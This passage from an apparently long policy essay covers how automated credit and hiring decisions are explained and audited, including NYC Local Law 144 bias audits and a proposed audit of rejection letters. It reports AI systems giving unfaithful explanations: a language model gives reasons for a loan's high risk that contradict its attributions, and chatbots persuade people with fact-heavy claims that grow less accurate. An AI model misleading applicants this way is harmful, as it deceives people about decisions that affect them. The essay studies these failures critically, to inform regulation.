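Repetition does not help when different methods disagree. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, applied four methods to the same person and model and got markedly different results. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME on a model trained on public data about 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs but ranked them differently, and LIME's top input ranked eleventh in SHAP. On other credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) finds that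 two methods gave an applicant's age a positive or negative effect in several age groups where a third gave it hardly any. It recommends presenting such areas as uncertain, which is sensible, but a lender that must name its principal reasons has no way to report that uncertainty.

Some explanations disagree because they describe different models, and each may be faithful to its own. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same person, and finds that 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of the top three inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, as income and rent usually are, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

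#### Turning scores into sentences

Applicants cannot read a table of attributions, so some developers have a language model turn it into prose. Pratama and Tseng examined one of these texts. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the scoring model put the risk of default at 94%. The text gave his age, income and plans for the venture as reasons for the high risk, but according to the attributions, all three had lowered it. The text left out the size of the loan, which had raised the risk most.

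This was a single case with a small language model, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. The model had already been instructed to describe the supplied factors and invent nothing. Pratama and Tseng suspect that it relied on common assumptions about credit, such as the idea that business ventures are risky. Such errors are the hardest for an applicant to notice, because she shares those assumptions.

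### Explainers with something to lose

Bordt and colleagues distinguish situations in which both sides want the best explanation from those in which their interests conflict. An engineer looking for a fault in her own model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that expects a customer to challenge a refusal has reason to prefer one the customer cannot use.

The bank can shape its explanation without saying anything untrue, because it can choose the method, its settings and the group of people with whom it compares the applicant. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a public set of German credit data. That leaves ample room for the "explanation hacking" that Huang and Grote describe. A complex model has no single correct explanation, so an outsider could hardly prove that the bank chose wrongly. Organisations can also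 design explanations to mislead.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that when interests conflict, such explanations are trivial at best and harmful at worst, and that anyone who can query the model should ignore them and test it directly. Their point about the bank's freedom of choice is convincing, but their conclusion goes too far. An applicant is not a trained examiner, and even a self-serving explanation can show her that the bank has counted a debt she never had. The bank's interests are also not wholly opposed to hers, because it loses money when it mistakenly refuses a good customer.

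A bank would lose much of this freedom if it had to choose its method, settings and comparison group before deciding any applications, and then use them for everyone. The choice might still be arbitrary, but the bank could not adapt it to a customer who looked likely to complain.

### How persuasive a conversation can be

A chatbot that defends a refusal could be more convincing than a letter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared conversations with fixed messages that the same AI models had written on the same political issues. The conversations changed opinions 41% more with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. More than a third of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained a month later. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that arguments packed with facts and evidence were the most persuasive, but that they tended to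 be less accurate the more facts and evidence they contained.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI models and people across 18,978 conversations. On political questions, the models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters who had prepared for hours and could earn bonuses. The models' messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

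The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had made things up.

The effect extended from opinions to actions. Participants in another of these experiments could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with an AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

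#### From politics to a refused loan

An applicant has more at stake than a participant who answers questions about public policy or gives away a few pence. She also knows her own finances and may distrust the bank from the start. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' research had chosen to take part in paid studies, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research that found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but neither work measured whether people gave up a claim of their own.

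Other differences make the applicant more vulnerable. She can look up figures about immigration, but not how the bank's model works. The chatbot also has an easier task than a fundraiser, because the refusal stands if she does nothing. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI models' effect on opinion fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after five to ten months, but by then a refused applicant in the United States would have missed the 60-day deadline for asking the lender for its reasons.

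The chatbot's instructions may matter a lot. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but that ordinary informative conversations had no detectable effect.

If this holds for loans, a chatbot that only reports what is in the file is much less worrying than one instructed to defend the bank, and regulators could read those instructions. But the comparison with political persuasion is limited, because political persuasion usually has to change an opinion that someone already holds. An applicant has no earlier opinion about what the model did with her postcode, so a single false sentence may be enough to convince her.

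### When questions expose a false explanation

The rejected nurse might ask, "Would you have chosen me if our genders had been swapped?" A chatbot that answers from its own explanation will probably tell him that gender played no part, since its explanations never mentioned it. If the system instead reruns the decision with both candidates' genders swapped, he learns that his chance of being chosen rises from 26% to 70%. The system would have to run each version many times, because the result of a single run could be due to chance.

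A question is therefore most useful when it makes the software decide again. Questions that only produce more text can still reveal a contradiction, for instance if the chatbot gives his age as the reason on Monday and his experience on Tuesday. Documents can do this too, as when CK's good credit score was inconsistent with the refusal of her phone contract. But someone has to notice the contradiction, and a fluent chatbot can explain it away in its next message. In the experiment, loan officers who talked freely with a chatbot abandoned almost all the correct judgments that the AI contradicted.

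Bordt and colleagues add that people have reason to give honest explanations when they will deal with each other again, since they lose trust if a lie is discovered later. A refused applicant may never return to the bank, so the bank has little such reason to be honest in its conversation with her. But the bank has thousands of such conversations, and if applicants or their representatives could compare them, giving one person a false answer would be riskier.

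### Making explanations more faithful

The most direct remedy is to have software calculate every answer from the model that made the decision, as TalkToModel does. This works well for what-if questions, which have a definite answer. Questions that begin with "why" remain harder, because the software must use a method such as SHAP, with all its ambiguity. Where a language model writes the answer, Pratama and Tseng recommend checking three things before anyone sees it:

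- every factor in the text was among those supplied;
- the text gives the right direction for each one;
- the most important factor appears.

If the text fails, the system sends a fixed template instead. The explanation of the $92,000 loan would have failed all three checks. The checks take little effort to run, and every lender that uses such texts should run them. But they compare the text only with the attributions, which may themselves be wrong.

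When a language model makes the decision itself, Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to match the explanation. Another model removes every fact that the explanation did not cite, and the first model decides again without having seen the original file. In the religion example, the other model would remove the sentence about religion before the second decision. On questions with planted hints, the correlation between a hint's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for the other.

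This method is attractive for hiring and lending, where the omitted fact is often one that should not count. But it can also remove a fact that should count. If the explanation of an approval omits a large debt, the second decision will ignore the debt. Other facts in the file may still reveal the deleted one, as a first name can reveal gender. The method also keeps reasons that the explanation cites but that made no difference to the first decision.

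Stored transcripts would help with disputes if they also included the model version, the applicant's data and the result of each query, which an examiner needs to check an answer a year later. Young found hints disclosed far more often in written reasoning than in final answers, which is a reason to keep any written reasoning too. The applicant should get a copy of the conversation, because otherwise only the bank can prove what its chatbot told her. These records contain sensitive data, so the bank should delete them once the time for a challenge has passed.

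Penalties for false explanations would give banks a reason to pay for these measures. They are easiest to apply to statements that are clearly true or false, such as a claim that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had €3,000 less debt. But a bank can pick the most harmless of 100 true counterfactuals without saying anything false, and the threat of a fine may encourage banks to give vaguer explanations. Penalties would therefore need to cover misleading omissions too. American credit law already forbids lenders from leaving out a principal reason.

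#### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin proposes that we stop explaining opaque models in important decisions and use interpretable ones instead, and Metikoš supports this. With a short scorecard, the bank can show the applicant the points that produced her result, and she or an adviser can check the addition. The bank does not have to choose an approximation of the model.

The usual objection to replacing a complex model with a simpler one is that accuracy falls. In Pratama and Tseng's tests, the complex model gave a random defaulter a higher risk than a random good borrower 95% of the time, compared with 87% for logistic regression. The difference affected applicants as well as the lender, and many applicants would rather get a loan than a faithful explanation of why they were refused. Among 5,095 people who repaid, logistic regression classed 570 as likely to default, while the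 complex model classed only 40 that way.

This comparison is too harsh on interpretable models. Logistic regression is only one of them, and a lender could also try short lists of rules or curves that show each input's effect. The gap also depends on the data, and a lender can measure it before choosing a model. It would be reasonable to expect a lender that wants to use an opaque model to show how many more good borrowers the model accepts.

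Readable models also leave the bank some freedom. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where interests conflict. The bank still chooses the inputs, and one input may summarize many others. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the lender's own loan grade already reflected earlier defaults, so the complex model hardly used the separate entry for defaults, and its explanations would not mention them. A scorecard that used the same grade would also leave them out. The applicant could read every line and still not learn that an old default, perhaps someone else's, had led the bank to refuse her the loan.

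## Audits: New York City's hiring law and checks on explanations

An applicant can seldom tell whether an explanation is true, because she has only one letter and cannot run the model, but an auditor with thousands of letters and access to the model could check. New York City was the first place to require independent audits of commercial decision software, under a 2021 ordinance on hiring tools, Local Law 144. The audits compare how groups of candidates fare, but do not check what employers tell candidates about their rejections. Employers have published few of these audits.

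### What Local Law 144 requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify job applicants or employees up for promotion. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), it applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that counts a software score for 40% of a decision, and an interview and a written test for 30% each, must therefore have the software audited. Another employer can use the same software without an audit if it counts all three equally and never lets the score overrule the rest.

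An employer that falls under the law has three duties:

- An independent auditor must have carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary on its website, with the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios for each group.
- Candidates who live in the city must get at least 10 business days' notice, including which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

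Employers do not have to offer an alternative selection process, but if they do, the notice must tell candidates how to request it. The law gives rejected candidates no right to reasons or a review. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it also does not require employers to act on a bad audit result, although laws against discrimination still apply.

### One impact ratio

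An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In an example from the city's rule, an employer uses software to screen CVs:

- Black applicants: 170 selected of 390, or 43.6%;
- White applicants, the most selected group: 412 of 797, or 51.7%;
- impact ratio for Black applicants: 43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". The ratio for Black applicants passes, but the same example gives a ratio of 0.79 for Native American or Alaska Native women, a group of only 17 applicants.

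The software rejected 220 Black applicants. If it had selected Black applicants at the same rate as White ones, about 32 more would have gone through, but the ratio does not show whether a particular rejected applicant would have been among them, or whether the software read her CV correctly. If it overlooked her professional licence and selected a less qualified Black applicant in her place, it would still have selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and the ratio would still be 0.84. Even a ratio of exactly 1 is compatible with any number of individual mistakes, as long as they fall evenly on the groups.

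The ratio can also mislead about groups. For tools that give scores, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median, regardless of the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

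Many candidates also do not state their race or sex. The city's example has 250 such people and leaves them out of the calculation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing how much this could matter by assuming that they all belong to the group being assessed. If all 250 were Black and the software rejected them all, the selection rate would be 170 / 640 = 26.6% and the ratio 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Neither extreme is likely, but they make the published ratio of 0.84 look much less exact.

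### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that it gives the tool too little weight for the law to apply. Outsiders cannot check either, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students also never submitted applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email. The share of employers that had posted an audit, 5%, may be too high for employers in general,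 because the researchers added employers already known to have posted one to the list they sampled from.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and collected 116 audits in 44 reports, published up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, whereas only 9 of 386 ratios were in the earlier study. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts audits rather than ratios, and an audit with thirty ratios is included if just one is low. Some candidates' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits. Under the extreme assumption described above, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown candidates resembled the known ones, 28% could be.

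Some published audits are close to worthless because their figures don't measure how the tool treats people. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real cases, and they did so in 16% of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose candidate scores came from a random number generator, and test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

Employers may never publish their worst audit results. Auditors told researchers in interviews that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8. *Null Compliance* suggests a financial motive. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

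### A regulator that waited for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the main finding was that DCWP had identified one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

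Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Companies that had published nothing were not on the lists, so the review could not find the most obvious violation, which is failing to publish a required audit.

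DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received hardly any. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, which is a weak defence when most of the test calls never reached it. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it got so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations nobody had reported, or to investigate fully the problems the Comptroller had found.

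Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so would gain from stricter enforcement. Their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

The department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients. In October 2026, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. When Gerchick and colleagues wrote in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. If the department assigns investigators who can analyse data to examine hiring tools, they could do much more than check whether a document is on a website.

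### What the British regulator examined

In November 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, reported on its audits of developers and providers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names, which the regulator considered too inaccurate for monitoring bias. New York's rules also forbid inferred data in bias audits. That is sensible, but it leaves the gaps in demographic data that Gerchick and colleagues found, because only candidates can supply the missing information.

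These audits concerned data protection, including whether candidates learned how the software used their information. In 2020, the same regulator and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance on explanations. It distinguishes six kinds: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and performance, and the system's effects on people. An auditor can check most of these against documents, but checking the reasons for a decision requires running the model.

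### How to audit explanations

Researchers have already compared stated reasons with what models do, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with pairs of loan applications that differed only in religion. *AgentFairBench* (2026) applies a similar method to software agents, using invented profiles that differ only in the name. If the decision changes, the name alone changed it, which an impact ratio cannot establish. The benchmark also compares scores, because a lower score can lie beneath an identical decision. But tests on invented people cannot show whether a company told its real applicants the truth. For that, auditors would have to start from the letters it sent:

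1. Draw a random sample of refusals from the complete log of decisions.
2. Rerun each file unchanged and check that the result matches the log.
3. Compare the reason in the letter, and any answers the person got from a chatbot or an employee, with the reason that the system recorded.
4. Change the input named as the reason to a value typical of successful applicants, and rerun the model.
5. Do the same with the other inputs, one at a time.
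6. Count the letters that fail.

The second step guards against a company giving the auditors a better model than the one it uses. The Vienna court's expert wanted to make a similar check for CK, using a list of other people's scores, but this step covers the whole system.

In an invented example, a candidate scores 54 on a hiring tool with a pass mark of 60. Her rejection letter gives a lack of work experience as the reason.

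| Change to her file | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| Experience: 5 years instead of 2 | 55 |
| Career gap: none instead of 14 months | 63 |
| Different postcode | 54 |

The letter is technically true, because more experience would have raised her score by one point. But nobody told her that the gap lowered her score by nine points and lost her the interview.

Suppose the employer rejected 10,000 people and the auditors test 400 of the letters, recording each failure under the first check that reveals it:

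| Result | Letters |
|---|---|
| The letter gives a different reason from the log | 10 |
| Improving the named input does not raise the score | 50 |
| An input the letter omits has a larger effect | 28 |
| No mismatch found | 312 |

The failure rate is 88 / 400 = 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 26%, so between 1,800 and 2,600 of the 10,000 people probably received a wrong or misleading reason.

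The auditors should look at scores as well as decisions. If an applicant falls short on three counts, the reason she received may be true even though correcting that one input would not get her through. A letter that states a counterfactual is easier to test. If it states that five years' experience would have been enough, the auditors can enter five years and check whether the applicant gets through.

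The count depends partly on how large an effect must be to matter, which the auditors have to decide beforehand. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which proposes a way to test single hiring decisions, warns that a strict threshold gives human reviewers too many cases and a lax one misses harm. Its own threshold worked poorly when applied to a different dataset. Changing one input at a time can also miss effects that appear only when several inputs change together, or create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years' experience. If the software gives varying answers to the same file, as language models do, the auditors have to run each version many times.

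Local Law 144 could not support such an audit on its own, because it does not require employers to give reasons. American lenders would be a better place to start, because they already have to send applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. The rules for lenders also forbid what the third row of the table describes.

#### What access the auditors need

The auditors need the version of the model that made the decisions, its settings and cutoff, each file as the model received it, and the letters and transcripts. They also need to choose the sample and the tests themselves. They don't need the source code if they can run the model freely. A company worried about secrets or personal data can have the auditors work on its premises.

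Under the New York law, auditors would often lack the access they need to check explanations. Most employers rent their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that typically neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the vendor's system and training data. The city regulates employers within its borders but not developers elsewhere. The AI Act handles this better, because it requires the provider to prepare the technical file and gives authorities access to it.

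### Why auditors need complaints and complaints need records

An employee who tells a candidate that her experience was the problem may sincerely believe it, but nobody can check later whether the employee was right unless the company has kept her file, the model version and a note of the conversation. *Pramana* (2026), which proposes a way to record what AI systems claim and on what evidence, notes that auditing an opaque hiring tool means reconstructing each candidate's score from logs afterwards. It suggests creating a record for every candidate as the system runs, which both the candidate and an auditor could use. This is more reliable than reconstruction, but someone still has to read the records to find bad decisions.

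Candidates need documents even to complain, because DCWP asks them for the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation. A candidate who never received a notice may not know that the employer used a tool, so employers that break the notice rule are harder to report.

Auditors depend on complaints for a different reason. A random sample is good at measuring common faults and bad at finding rare ones. If a fault affects one letter in 1,000, the chance that a sample of 400 contains even one example is

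1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%.

A single odd letter would also look like an accident, but if a dozen people write that the software counted parental leave as unemployment, the auditors know which files to pull and which input to change. They should keep those files separate from the random sample because contested cases are not representative, here or on Facebook.

This is also a reason to record what people ask, including questions that never become formal complaints. If a company deletes its chatbot transcripts every month, it loses its best source of things to test.

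### Who pays the auditor

New York's rule excludes auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose another next year. Gerchick and colleagues collected reports by eleven auditing organisations, two of which, Holistic AI and DCI Consulting, produced 20% each. One auditor graded tools as having "passed" various standards even where most candidates' race or sex was missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool, perhaps partly because clients do not publish failures.

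There is good evidence from another field that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In an experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and subjected them to spot checks. These auditors reported much more truthfully than those the factories had hired, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. A city could copy this by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. It could also publish every audit in one place, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, so that no employer could quietly withdraw one.

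Even an honest audit of a sample only estimates how many letters are misleading, without identifying everyone who received one. In the example, the employer can send corrected letters to the 88 people whose letters failed, but about 2,100 others with misleading letters were not in the sample. The employer should therefore have to look for the cause of the failures and, if they share one, rerun all 10,000 files. In the same way, the tribunal rulings against Robodebt should have led the department to reopen similar debts.

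### When the tool changes

Employers in New York can rely on a bias audit for a year, however often the vendor updates the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether a new ratio reflected a new tool or new candidates. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

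Audits of explanations would go out of date in the same way, and the letter template can change as well as the model. An easy safeguard is to keep a few hundred test files and rerun them after every update. If the scores or the stated reasons shift by more than an agreed amount, the company has to commission a new audit. It must also keep the old version of the model, because an applicant rejected in February needs an explanation of the model that rejected her, and the March model may give a different one.
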